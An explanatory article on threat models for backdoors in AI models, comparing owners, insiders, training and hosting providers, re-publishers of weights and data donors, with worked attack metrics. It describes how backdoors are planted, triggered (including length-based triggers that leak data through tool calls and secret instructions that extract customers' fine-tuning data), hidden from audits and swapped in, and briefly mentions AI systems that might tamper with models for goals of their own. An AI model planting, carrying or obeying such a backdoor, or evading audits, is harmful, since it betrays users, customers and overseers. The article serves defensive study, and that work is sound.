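# Threat models for backdoors in AI models: the owner, the service provider, the re-publisher of weights and the data donor

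## What a model backdoor is and how a model reaches its users

A backdoor in an AI model is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition holds; otherwise the model works as its users expect. This condition, called the trigger, can be a phrase, a mark on an image or, in some recent attacks, just the length of the input. The payload is what the model does when the trigger is present, such as approving a fraudulent claim, revealing confidential instructions or answering a request it would normally refuse. The idea goes back to the 2017 BadNets paper, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits with the first backdoor attack through training data.

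The person who plants a backdoor could be an employee of the company that trained the model, a contractor, a stranger who uploads an altered copy, or a stranger whose web page ended up in the training data. These people can change very different things, and a check that would expose one of them may be useless against another.

### Weights, training and release

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides a language model into weights, which are large tables of numbers, and the code that turns those numbers into output. Training sets the weights. A program shows the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or a fragment of one) with the actual next token, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The model's habits come from these examples,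 not from rules written by engineers. In most attacks the backdoor also comes from the examples, so a reviewer has no suspicious line of code to find.

The engineers who run the training choose its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how far each step shifts the weights), the batch size (how many examples go into a step) and the number of steps. During training they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Fine-tuning takes an existing checkpoint and trains it further on a smaller dataset, usually for one task. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, explains that subtracting a table of weights in the original model from the same table in the fine-tuned model leaves exactly what the fine-tuning changed. Most of that difference concerns the ordinary task, but if the fine-tuner also planted a backdoor, the difference includes the changes that produce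 it. Some fine-tuners leave the original tables alone and publish only the changes as an adapter, a small file that alters the base model when a user merges it in.

The owner of a finished model can keep the weights private and let customers send the model text over the internet. Or the owner can publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. People who download the weights normally don't get the training data or the full training procedure.

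### The two requirements, and how to measure them

A backdoor has to meet two requirements at once, and Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, write them as a pair of formulas. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ an ordinary input, $y$ the answer that the model ought to give, $T(x)$ the same input with the trigger in it, and $y^{*}$ the output that the attacker wants. Then

$$f(x) \approx y \quad \text{(ordinary inputs)}$$

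$$f(T(x)) = y^{*} \quad \text{(triggered inputs)}$$

The first line protects the attacker, because users are unlikely to keep a model that works badly. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes an attacker who preserves ordinary performance so that downstream users will adopt the model. The second line is an idealisation, because real backdoors sometimes fail to fire and sometimes fire when they shouldn't. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work, and that in some models a single token of the original is enough. So $T(x)$ stands for a family of inputs, some of which the attacker never chose. This helps a defender who is searching for the trigger.

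Each requirement has its own measure. Clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger, and for a task with right and wrong answers it is simply the share that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that produce } y^{*}}{\text{all triggered inputs tested}}$$

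A backdoored model can have a high attack success rate even when its clean performance is almost normal, as in this invented example. A bank adopts a model that sorts e-mail into fraudulent and genuine, and an attacker has backdoored it to pass fraudulent messages containing a certain phrase as genuine. The bank tests the model on 1,000 ordinary e-mails, none of which contains the phrase. The model sorts 938 correctly, and an untouched copy would sort 942 correctly. Clean performance is therefore 93.8 per cent against 94.2, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. When someone who knows the phrase adds it to 200 fraudulent e-mails, the model passes 190 of them, an attack success rate of 95 per cent.

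To interpret a published figure, a reader needs to know the baseline, which e-mails were tested and how replies were scored. Without the phrase, the model might still pass 12 of the same 200 e-mails by mistake, so the attack starts from a baseline of 6 per cent. The test has to use only fraudulent e-mails, because the model would call genuine ones genuine even without the phrase, and each would wrongly count as a success. *BadTemplate* (2026), which tests its attack on tasks such as spam detection, counts a reply as correct if the expected label occurs anywhere in it. That rule can credit a reply that mentions the label only to reject it.

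The bank could not have run the second test, because it did not know the phrase. It would have seen 93.8 per cent and been satisfied. Experiments on real models show the same pattern. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that the clean accuracy of poisoned adapters stayed between 0.945 and 0.968 however many poisoned examples went into the training set, while the attack success rate rose to about half at 19 poisoned examples and above 90 per cent from 23. Clean accuracy alone would have given no reason to prefer one adapter to another.

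### Planting a backdoor and switching it on

An attacker plants a backdoor during training or by altering the model afterwards, and the payload appears when the model is in use. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who has white-box access while planting the backdoor, and so can see the model's internals and training procedure. To exploit the backdoor, the attacker needs only black-box access, which is the ability to send the model text like any other user.

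Different people can carry out the two acts. Wen and colleagues distinguish a data provider, who supplies part of the training data and is the attacker in their study, from the model owner, who trains on it, and the end users, who talk to the finished model. In their first scenario, the user colludes with the attacker, or is the attacker, and deliberately sends an input that meets the condition, which is easy to do with a public chatbot.

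In Wen and colleagues' other scenario, the trigger is a conversation that grows past a certain length, so an innocent user who keeps talking will eventually activate the backdoor. The model may then issue a tool call (a structured request to an outside program) that sends private context to the attacker. The researchers present this as a proof of concept, and it works most directly where the model's output can start outside actions without a person confirming them. Still, it undercuts a statement in NIST's taxonomy, published a year earlier, that backdoor attacks require control of both training data and test data, because an attacker who chooses a trigger that occurs in normal use doesn't need to control the test data.

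A trigger phrase could also arrive in a document that a user asks the model to summarise. The user would then activate the backdoor without typing anything unusual. The document's author may not be the person who planted the backdoor.

### From data to user

NIST notes that different organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application development for generative AI. A hypothetical model that starts in a laboratory and ends up drafting letters for an insurance company shows where each attacker could insert a backdoor.

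The laboratory first collects text, much of it from the public web. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens for efficient training, and nobody reads that much text. The data donor, an outsider whose text, images or labels end up in someone else's training set, can act at this stage. The donor may publish pages and hope that the laboratory collects them. NIST also describes a more deliberate method, in which an attacker buys lapsed web domains that a published dataset still links to and replaces the content.

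During pre-training, the model then learns to predict the next token across all of that text. The model owner and any insider with the right permissions have the widest access of anyone on the path, since they can alter the data, the training code, the hyperparameters or the weights. If the laboratory pays another company to run the training, that service provider may have much of the same access.

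In post-training, the laboratory turns a text predictor into an assistant. It fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers, then trains it further on people's judgements of which replies are better. The insiders keep their access throughout. Data donors get another chance to plant a backdoor, because laboratories may gather these answers and judgements from large numbers of people.

The laboratory then releases the weights on a public hub. The largest is Hugging Face, which hosts more than 1.8 million models according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). Anyone can become a re-publisher by downloading the checkpoint and uploading it again, with or without changes. A malicious re-publisher may give the copy a name that differs from the original by a letter or two, which *PickleBall* lists among the tricks that have carried over from ordinary software to model hubs. This attacker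 has the weights but lacks the laboratory's data, training recipe and machines.

Most re-uploads have an ordinary, useful purpose. A large model needs more memory than many computers have, so volunteers round its numbers to fewer digits and publish the result in a compact format such as GGUF, which Kellas and colleagues describe as built for fast loading and use. Rounding changes almost every number in the file, so the smaller version won't match the original even if the volunteer did nothing else. The insurance company that downloads it therefore can't rule out other changes by checking whether the two files match.

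The insurer now wants the model to write in the company's style, so it hires a service provider to fine-tune the model on past correspondence. The provider sees the insurer's data, chooses the hyperparameters and returns a checkpoint or an adapter. The insurer's customers also become data donors, though no one really intended this, because the dataset includes their letters.

Hosting is the last step before the model reaches the insurer's users. Another provider may run the model on its own machines and send back the replies. That provider can swap the weights or alter the text sent to the model, and the insurer has no model files to examine. The insurer therefore cannot use methods such as Microsoft's scanner, which needs those files. Users can supply a trigger, but using the model does not by itself let them plant a backdoor.

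An attack early on this path can reach users at the end of it. NIST reports that researchers have found backdoors in pre-trained models that persist after downstream users fine-tune the models and after additional safety training.

### Backdoors in the weights and malware in the file

A model file can also carry ordinary malware, which people often confuse with a backdoor. Microsoft distinguishes the two by what executes. Malware is code, and an attacker who hides it in a model file can make it run on the victim's machine as soon as the file loads. A backdoor in the weights is a learned behavior that runs no code of its own, and it affects the output only when somebody uses the model and a particular condition is met.

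Malware can reach users through the file format in which a model is saved. For years Python programmers have saved models with pickle, a tool that stores an object as a series of instructions and rebuilds it by carrying them out. Those instructions can call nearly any Python function, and researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or give an outsider remote control of the machine that loads them. Hugging Face introduced SafeTensors, a safer format that stores only the values of the weights, in 2022. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle models in 44.9 per cent of them.

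Existing defences against this kind of attack partly work. Scanners look for forbidden function calls, but a file can evade them by using a call missing from their list. Restricted loaders permit only a short list of approved calls. Kellas and colleagues built a loader that derives its approved list from the software library that produced the model. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8 per cent of the harmless ones.

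Safe file formats and malware scanners don't protect against a backdoor in the weights. The backdoor consists of ordinary numbers, and SafeTensors, the safest available format, stores them unchanged. A malware scanner can correctly pass the file because the backdoor isn't malicious code.

Some attacks fall between the two. Chat models come with a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the single stretch of text that the model reads. *BadTemplate* puts the backdoor there and needs no training. The weights stay identical to those of the honest release, so comparing them with a reference copy (a trusted original checkpoint) would turn up nothing, and someone has to read the template to find the backdoor. NIST also lists architectural backdoors, in which the attacker changes the structure of the network. This requires access to the model's design or to the place where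 training happens.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they can change and what they know. It should also identify the victim, who trains on, adopts or uses what the attacker altered. NIST divides access into separate capabilities, including control over training data, labels, model parameters and source code. It grades the attacker's knowledge on a scale from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows the training data, architecture and hyperparameters, and a black-box attacker knows almost nothing. Grey-box covers everything in between, including an attacker who has the weights but not the training data, which is usually the re-publisher's position.

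Wen and colleagues define the threat model for their own attack. The attacker wants the model to take a specific malicious action, such as leaking a developer's hidden instructions, only when the input meets the length condition. The attacker can slip a small number of examples into a fine-tuning dataset but has no access to the weights, the hyperparameters or the deployment. The attacker also knows the data format and can estimate how many tokens an input contains. The victims are the model owner and any user who is not colluding with the attacker. Under those conditions 90 poisoned examples were enough, but without them that number is of very little use for judging anyone's actual risk.

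Khilar assumes a much stronger attacker, who chooses the trigger, the payload and which weights to train. One version of this attacker adds a penalty to the training objective that suppresses the signal that Khilar's detection method uses. In all eight models trained this way, the method failed to return the trigger as its top candidate, while the attack success rate stayed at 1.00. A data donor could not do this, because a donor cannot change the training objective. Khilar also reviews mathematical work showing that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect, even with access to all the weights. Those proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly.

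The claim "this model can be backdoored" is therefore not very informative, because an attacker with enough access can backdoor almost any model. A useful claim specifies the attacker's access and what the victim can inspect. Khilar's auditor has the suspect weights, the base model they came from and about five clean fine-tunes of that base, far more than a company has when it rents a model over the internet.

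Wen and colleagues complain that attack scenarios in this field are often underspecified or inconsistent, and the paper on neuron pruning is an example. Its attacker "may poison fine-tuning data", which an outside donor could do, but also checks the attack success rate of the tuned model to validate the attack. A donor could do that only after the victim had finished training and opened the model to outside users, too late to adjust the poison. So an attacker who can tune, test and try again is the one running the fine-tuning.

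## Listing who could have altered the model and what each could change

An author can avoid that kind of confusion by first listing everyone who handled the model and what each of them could change. The list should include parties with no apparent motive, because an attacker can take over an honest company's account. For the insurer in the earlier example, the list would start with the laboratory's staff, include the customers whose letters were used in fine-tuning, and end with the company that hosts the finished model.

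The table below groups the parties who could have altered the model under the four kinds of attacker. The training procedure includes the hyperparameters and the objective, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The architecture and code are the network's structure and the software that trains or runs it. The files shipped with the weights include the chat template and the configuration. Behaviour at run time means control over the model's input and output and over which model answers. A later section covers what each attacker knows.

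| Attacker | Training data | Training procedure | Final weights | Architecture and code | Files shipped with the weights | Behaviour at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner or insider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the owner also hosts |
| Service provider | If it trains | If it trains | Yes | Yes, but a client may notice | Yes | If it hosts |
| Re-publisher | Only for its own further training | Only for its own further training | Yes | Yes, but a user may notice | Yes | No |
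| Data donor | Its own contributions | No | Only through the victim's training | No | No | No |

The row for owners and insiders covers what the whole company could change, and most employees can change much less. Someone who only writes sample answers has roughly a data donor's access. Someone who packages the release may be able to replace the weights and the chat template without having seen the training data. Once an owner publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own machines, where the owner has no control.

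Sources disagree about whether a training provider can change the model's architecture. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a survey that deals mainly with image classifiers, holds that the provider can't, because the client supplies the structure and would notice a different one. NIST considers architectural backdoors possible when a client outsources training to a more powerful party such as a cloud service. The answer depends on what the client specified and whether anyone examines the returned model. A client who supplied only a dataset has no structure to compare with the result.

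A hosting provider can control what users receive without changing the weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence, BackdoorAlign, that relies on this ability. The provider puts a secret prefix of 150 random tokens in front of each of 11 examples of safe answers, then mixes the examples into the data a customer has uploaded for fine-tuning. When the model is in use, the provider puts the same prefix in front of every message. The model then behaves almost as safely as it did before the fine-tuning, with virtually no loss on the customer's task.

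BackdoorAlign is in effect a backdoor with a benign payload, and a malicious host could attach a harmful payload in the same way. The host may not even need to change the weights. It could send every message that contains a chosen phrase to a different model, and users would see the same behaviour that a backdoor produces.

The re-publisher never had the laboratory's training data, but it can substitute other data. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) reviews an early attack in which the attacker downloads a published model and works backwards from it to construct artificial inputs that replace the missing data. The attacker then designs a trigger that strongly activates certain neurons and retrains only the part of the network between those neurons and the output. The altered model kept its ordinary accuracy, and the attack had a high success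 rate. When a victim adapted the model to a new task, the trigger could lower its accuracy but could not make it give a chosen answer, because the attacker didn't know the new task's labels.

A re-publisher can also edit the weights directly. Li, Liu and colleagues describe an editing method that needs about 15 examples and worked on language models up to the 13-billion-weight Llama 2. But in their own tests, weight-editing attacks that had succeeded on earlier models lost much of their effect on modern open models. So "yes" in the column for final weights means that the attacker can set the weights to any values, though it may not be able to find values that produce a working backdoor.

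A data donor changes the weights only indirectly, because the victim's training run determines how much effect the donor's examples have. Donating data gives the donor no control at run time. However, someone who maintains a popular web page might have both training data control and resource control, NIST's term for the ability to alter documents or web pages that a model reads while in use. The threat model should list the two separately.

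### How published lists divide the attackers

Li and colleagues distinguish three scenarios by what the victim gets from outside. In the dataset scenario, the victim trains on somebody else's data, and the attacker can alter only that data. In the platform scenario, the victim sends a clean dataset, a model structure and a training schedule to another company's machines, and the attacker can alter the data and the schedule during the run. In the model scenario, the victim adopts a finished model, either as files or through an API (an interface for sending requests to a model on someone else's machines), and the attacker can change everything except the inference pipeline, the steps that turn an input into an output when the model is in use.

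*A Comprehensive Overview of Backdoor Attacks in Large Language Models* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) applies these scenarios to language models almost unchanged. It treats the dataset attacker as black-box and the model publisher, who controls the parameters, structure and training data, as white-box. In all of these scenarios the victim takes something from outside, so they don't cover an insider who sabotages an employer's own model.

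Gao and colleagues list six attack surfaces: code poisoning, outsourcing, pretrained models, data collection, collaborative learning and post-deployment. Outsourcing corresponds to the service provider that trains the model, pretrained models to the re-publisher, and data collection to the data donor. The other three involve people the table above leaves out.

In code poisoning, the attacker alters a software library that other people use for training. In the attack that Gao and colleagues review, the attacker changes the code that calculates the error during training so that it also creates triggered examples while the victim's model trains. The attacker never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. Gao and colleagues consider this the attack surface that requires the least access and could affect the most victims, so having more control over a model doesn't necessarily let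 an attacker reach more victims.

In collaborative learning, many participants train on their own data and send weight changes to a server, which combines them. A participant can do more than a data donor because it can submit altered weights as well as train on altered data. In one experiment, one malicious participant acting in a single round immediately raised the attack success rate to 100 per cent, although the rate fell as the others continued training.

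Post-deployment attacks change the weights while the model is running. The attacker might be another customer renting the same physical machine, who exploits a hardware flaw to flip bits in its memory. Researchers calculated that flipping 84 bits out of 88 million would be enough to backdoor a small image classifier, but they did not carry out the hardware step. An inspection before deployment would find nothing, because the weights are still intact. These experiments date from 2020 or earlier, and most concern image models. But language models also depend on shared libraries and rented machines, so the developers of those libraries and the operators of those machines belong on the list.

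NIST lists attackers' capabilities rather than who the attackers might be. For predictive AI, meaning systems such as classifiers, it lists training data control, model control, testing data control, source code control, query access and label limit. Label limit is a restriction, under which the attacker can supply examples but not choose their labels. For generative AI, it lists training data control, query access, resource control and model control. Source code control is not on this second list, although NIST discusses software dependencies separately under supply-chain attacks.

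NIST's approach is useful because an author can combine powers to describe an attacker whom nobody has named, but its categories are sometimes too broad. Model control, for example, covers both openly accessible weights and public fine-tuning APIs. Someone with the weights can set any of them to any value, while a customer of a fine-tuning API can change them only by uploading examples.

Li, Liu and colleagues separate those two cases in their unified threat model for fine-tuning. They describe four kinds of access: manipulating the training data, reading and writing the parameters, distributing a backdoored adapter, and using a black-box fine-tuning interface. In the last, the attacker is a customer who corrupts the service provider's model. Unlike an ordinary data donor, the customer can test an attack by uploading data, looking at the output and uploading again. They exclude attacks that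 work only through inputs at run time, and they mention poisoning during pre-training only as background. A threat model based on their list alone would therefore miss a dishonest host and people who poison web pages.

### Whether the attacker's power grows from dataset to model

Li and colleagues claim that the attacker's powers grow, and the defender's shrink, from the dataset scenario through the platform scenario to the model scenario. They infer that an attack designed for the dataset scenario can also occur in the other two, and that a defence designed for the model scenario can also be used in the others. If this always held, a company unsure of its attacker could prepare for a malicious model supplier and be ready for the other two scenarios.

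The claim holds for a supplier that collected the data, trained the model and published it. This supplier can do everything a dataset poisoner or a training platform can do, and can also choose the architecture. But many suppliers neither collected the data nor trained the model. A re-publisher controls the weights and accompanying files, while a training platform controls the original data and the training run. Neither has all the powers of the other, so they can't be ranked.

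A re-publisher can often imitate a data attack by training the model further on poisoned examples, but this affects only those who use its copy or something made from it. Examples planted in a laboratory's pre-training data could affect every model the laboratory builds from that run, including versions it never releases.

The host is a clearer exception. Li and colleagues say that the model supplier cannot control the inference pipeline, for example because a user may process an image before the model sees it. This is reasonable when the user has the model files, but their scenario also includes models behind an API, where the supplier runs most of the pipeline. The user can still alter an image before sending it, but cannot control what happens after that. A host may have taken no part in training, so it can have less power than the platform over how the model was made and more over what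 users see.

Gao and colleagues rank the attackers differently. They give the outsourced trainer "the maximum capability" and the highest attack success rate, above the supplier of a pretrained model, largely because they assume that the victim will adapt a pretrained model to a new task. The supplier therefore usually needs some knowledge of that task, and often has to calculate a trigger instead of choosing one freely. An outsourced trainer already knows the task and returns a model that the client will use as it is. Gao and colleagues give more weight to whether the backdoor still works when it reaches the victim than Li and colleagues, who count the components that an attacker can alter. Gao and colleagues' approach seems more useful to me for judging a real risk, though it requires knowing what the victim will do with the model.

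The claim is also doubtful on the defender's side. Li and colleagues themselves say that the defender can modify the trained model and control its use in the platform scenario, and can do the same in the model scenario if it has the files. The defender can do less only if it has just API access. A company that adopts a re-upload may be better placed than a client who outsourced the only training run, because it can often download the original release for comparison. Although the defender in the dataset scenario nominally controls everything, it can realistically clean the data only if somebody can find the poisoned examples, which NIST says may be very difficult in a large training corpus.

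### Who supplies the trigger

Even a complete table leaves out who will activate the backdoor. Wen and colleagues object that earlier papers often blur the parties and leave unclear who finally exploits the backdoor, and how. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, by Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), has similar gaps. It mentions three attack scenarios but lists only two, a poisoned dataset and outsourced training. It also assumes that the training procedure remains standard, so the outsourced trainer uses little more power than a data donor has. In both scenarios the attacker presents the trigger, and the paper does not discuss whether an innocent user might set off the backdoor.

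Wen and colleagues describe two scenarios, one with a colluding user and one with an ordinary user who sets off the trigger unknowingly, and the attacker needs different things in each. With a colluding user, the attacker or an accomplice must be able to send inputs to the finished model, and receives the reply directly. The trigger can be as rare as the attacker likes, because someone who knows it will type it.

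An attacker who relies on ordinary users to activate the backdoor does not need access to the finished model, but has to choose a trigger that will occur in normal use. The model's reply goes to the user, so an attacker who wants to steal information also needs a way to send it out, such as the tool call described earlier.

An attacker who only wants to cause harm may not need a channel. Gao and colleagues describe a backdoored programming assistant that recommended an old, insecure encryption method in contexts the attacker had chosen. A developer working in such a context would trigger the backdoor and might accept the suggestion, leaving a weakness in the finished software. This work dates from 2020 or earlier, so the idea that an ordinary user could activate a backdoor predates Wen and colleagues' paper, although they describe a colluding user as the common assumption.

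Some cases don't fit either description. Gao and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a sticky note on it. The attacker supplies the trigger but never uses the system, and the passengers are innocent. The equivalent for a language model is the trigger phrase in a summarised document, and placing it there requires resource control.

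The victim can also activate a backdoor by modifying the model. Li, Liu and colleagues describe an attack in which a model behaves normally until a user rounds its weights to make a smaller copy. In another attack, ordinary fine-tuning brings out the hidden behaviour, and the attacker doesn't need to know the user's data or settings. Experiments on the fine-tuning attack covered only models of up to three billion weights, and its success rate dropped sharply when the user's task conflicted with the payload. These attacks don't require anyone to type anything unusual, so a threat model has to record what the victim will do to the model after downloading it.

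People other than the attacker may also be able to supply a working trigger. Abad and colleagues found other patterns that activated the same backdoors in image classifiers. These alternatives still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time after defences had reduced the original trigger's success to the level of random guessing. The search used the models' internals, so an outsider would probably need the weights to repeat it, and the results may not carry over to language models. But if a company publishes the weights of a backdoored classifier, someone who had no part in planting the backdoor might be able to use it.

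## When the attacker is the model owner or an insider

The model owner has the widest access of any attacker. It also decides when to stop training and can test the backdoor as often as it likes before anyone outside sees the model. If the backdoor fires too rarely or spoils the model's ordinary answers, the owner can change a setting and train again, or go back to a checkpoint without either problem.

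Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, used this kind of control to make a planted behaviour very selective. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only with users who already leaned towards such views. The training data included counter-examples in which the user favoured a different politician or showed no such views, and the model refused. A data donor could supply these counter-examples, but could not add the penalty that Lamerton and Roger included in the training objective to keep the model's answers to ordinary messages close to the original model's.

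At every size, the behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to set it off. It appeared in no more than 2.5 per cent of similar conversations where the condition was missing, compared with 22 per cent for a version trained without counter-examples.

Lamerton and Roger then checked whether an auditor could find the loyalty by chatting with the model. Auditors who did not know which politician to ask about never found it with any of five standard techniques. Those who knew succeeded in at most 17 per cent of attempts with any one technique. A language model that read samples of the training data did better, picking out poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though less precisely than when they made up more.

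An honest company's staff hold the training data, so they can use it to check a dishonest colleague's work for backdoors. Customers of a dishonest company can do this only if the company gives them the data, and it could give them a cleaned copy. So even if an owner and a well-placed insider have the same technical powers, they have to hide the backdoor from different people.

### An owner that plants a backdoor as policy

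When the company is the attacker, its internal review offers little protection, because the reviewers work for the attacker. The company still has to keep its staff quiet and get the model past outsiders who examine it.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* that a company that publishes open weights could recover the private data on which a customer later fine-tunes the model, even if the customer never contacts the company again. Before release, the provider trains the model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating, word for word, a user message from its training data that starts with a given word. The customer then fine-tunes the model on private data and makes it available to the public. The model still follows the secret instruction after fine-tuning, so when the provider sends it through the public interface, the model repeats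 messages from the customer's data.

The researchers tested this on two Llama and two Qwen models of 3 to 32 billion weights. They planted the backdoor using 5,000 general conversations, then acted as the customer and fine-tuned on 5,000 different examples, either general or partly financial. Without any information about the customer's data, they recovered up to 76.3 per cent of the 5,000 messages exactly. The backdoor changed scores on a general knowledge test by a point or less.

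The provider needs only the access that any user has, but it must send many requests. It guesses common opening words from public datasets and collects 2,000 replies for each word that seems to occur in the customer's data, so 50 words require up to 100,000 replies and 300 words up to 600,000. Fifty words were enough to recover more than half of the messages in many of the tests. The highest recovery rate, 94.9 per cent for the 32-billion-weight model, assumes that the provider knows every opening word and how many messages start with each, and that it collects 200 replies per message, or a million for this dataset. A customer who monitors traffic might notice the same odd instruction arriving so often, although the provider could spread the requests over many accounts.

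The attack also depends on the customer calculating the model's error during fine-tuning on the users' messages as well as on the replies, which was the default in the popular Hugging Face library that the researchers used. When they calculated it on the replies alone, the average overlap between the model's output and real messages fell from 29.8 to 5.2 per cent. A model with no backdoor scored 13.4 per cent when it was fine-tuned in the ordinary way. A customer can therefore block this attack by changing the setting, even without suspecting that the model has a backdoor.

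Other defences did worse. Fine-tuning for longer strengthened the attack because the model memorised more of the customer's data. Differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit the influence of any single example, stopped the leak but cut the model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 14.0 per cent to at most 4.6 per cent.

The provider also has to know which public services run on its model. Many developers name their base model. To identify it when they don't, Zhang and colleagues planted a second trigger that only produces a fixed, meaningless reply. Two fine-tuned models that carried this trigger gave the reply 99 and 81 per cent of the time, and models without it never did.

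Owners use much the same technique openly to watermark their models. A trigger that produces a known, harmless reply lets an owner show that another model is a copy of its own. The owner may announce the watermark but keep the trigger secret, so that a copier can't easily remove it. Finding a planted trigger therefore doesn't prove an attack. Anyone assessing the threat also has to consider what the payload does and whether the owner told users about it.

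### Suspicions about DeepSeek-R1

At least one real owner has faced suspicion of this kind. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the US security company CrowdStrike tested R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself so that filters in DeepSeek's service could not affect the results. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer or setting, some of them politically sensitive in China, and sent each combination five times. A second language model graded the security of the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy on a sample of 85 replies that a person had also graded.

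R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases when the request included no such description, and in 27.2 per cent when the request mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, though its figures give 43 per cent, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred. R1 gave 250 replies to each description, so the Tibet result amounts to 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate.

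CrowdStrike reports statistically significant differences for several descriptions, including mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs. It tested 121 descriptions, so some would differ from the baseline by chance, and it doesn't say how it accounted for this. R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

These tests can't establish what DeepSeek intended. The same pattern could appear if a company deliberately trained a model to write weak code for certain groups, or if it trained the model only to follow Chinese content rules and accidentally taught it to associate those groups with bad behaviour. CrowdStrike finds the accidental explanation plausible and deliberate training to write insecure code unlikely, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

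The size of the effect doesn't show whether it was deliberate either. Many backdoors in published experiments fire far more reliably, but a careful attacker might keep the rate low. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting models from secret changes, describes a hypothetical coding model whose backdoor adds security flaws at a rate within the normal range for AI-written software. To distinguish a weak backdoor from an accident, an investigator would need the training data, the objective or the people who chose them, and DeepSeek controls access to all of these.

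*DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classes CrowdStrike's experiment as an incident because flawed code can cause harm. This classification doesn't require a finding about intent. The title of a newsletter by Uren (2025), *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suggests that suspicion isn't limited to Chinese owners.

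### An insider working against an honest owner

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, points out that insiders start with valid credentials and know the systems. Two of the incidents it describes are alleged thefts of trade secrets, which would leave the model unchanged. A third is closer to a backdoor. An intern allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code, according to a Chinese news source that Reuters cited. Few details are public, and the allegation involves no hidden trigger.

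The lack of confirmed cases is not very reassuring, because a successful insider would leave little to report. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely to tamper with a model. They judge insiders and terrorist organisations moderately likely to try, with terrorists less likely to succeed than states. They also include AI systems that develop goals of their own, though when they wrote, they thought such systems probably couldn't tamper with a model yet but might soon be able to. They leave out financially motivated criminals because theft and ransomware pay better.

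Banerjee and Aarne present this ranking as their assessment. It is a judgement based on motives, resources and penalties, not on a count of attacks. The categories also overlap, since an intelligence service can recruit an employee, so a threat model should record both who wants the backdoor (the nation-state) and who has the access (the insider).

Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main route. Outsiders can try to poison public web data, but most post-training data is private, so they think an attacker usually needs internal access to poison it. They acknowledge exceptions in a footnote, since some post-training data is public and users who rate a model's answers can influence its later training. An insider can also study the company's data filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check post-training data less strictly than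 web data, but they offer no measurements.

A colleague might still catch the insider by reading the data, because simple poisoned examples contain the trigger in plain text. But Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which a language model given a full description of the attack failed to filter out the poisoned examples. In another experiment they cite, a model learned both a trigger and its payload by generalising from data that contained neither. The data check that worked for Lamerton and Roger may therefore fail against an insider who disguises the examples.

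*AI Integrity* also describes controls that an insider would have to get past. A company can require several people to approve changes to a dataset or the release of a model. It can keep logs that nobody can edit, and it can slip known-bad examples into the data to check that its filters still catch them. It can also divide the work on filters between teams, so that few people understand the whole system. But dividing the work slows it down, and the few who do understand the whole system become more dangerous as insiders. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of these measures reduce productivity enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

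### Swapping the model

An insider could bypass the company's training process. In what Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap attack, the attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the genuine weights with its weights. Even if colleagues had reviewed the data, code and test results correctly, the company would still release the poisoned model.

The recommended defence is a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that will almost certainly differ if anyone changes the file. The company records the checksum of the genuine weights, ideally in a signed record, and compares it with that of the model in use. This works only for a finished model, because the weights change at every step of training and there is no fixed version to compare with. The check would also miss changes an insider made before the company recorded the checksum, because the record would then match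 the altered weights.

Banerjee and Aarne worry less about direct changes to the weights because they expect such changes to leave obvious traces. Their examples are setting weights to zero and adding random noise, both of which sharply increase a model's errors. Li, Liu and colleagues describe targeted editing, which aims to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone, so a company that watches only for a jump in errors could miss it. The threat model should therefore include insiders who can write to the final weights.

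### Executives and junior staff

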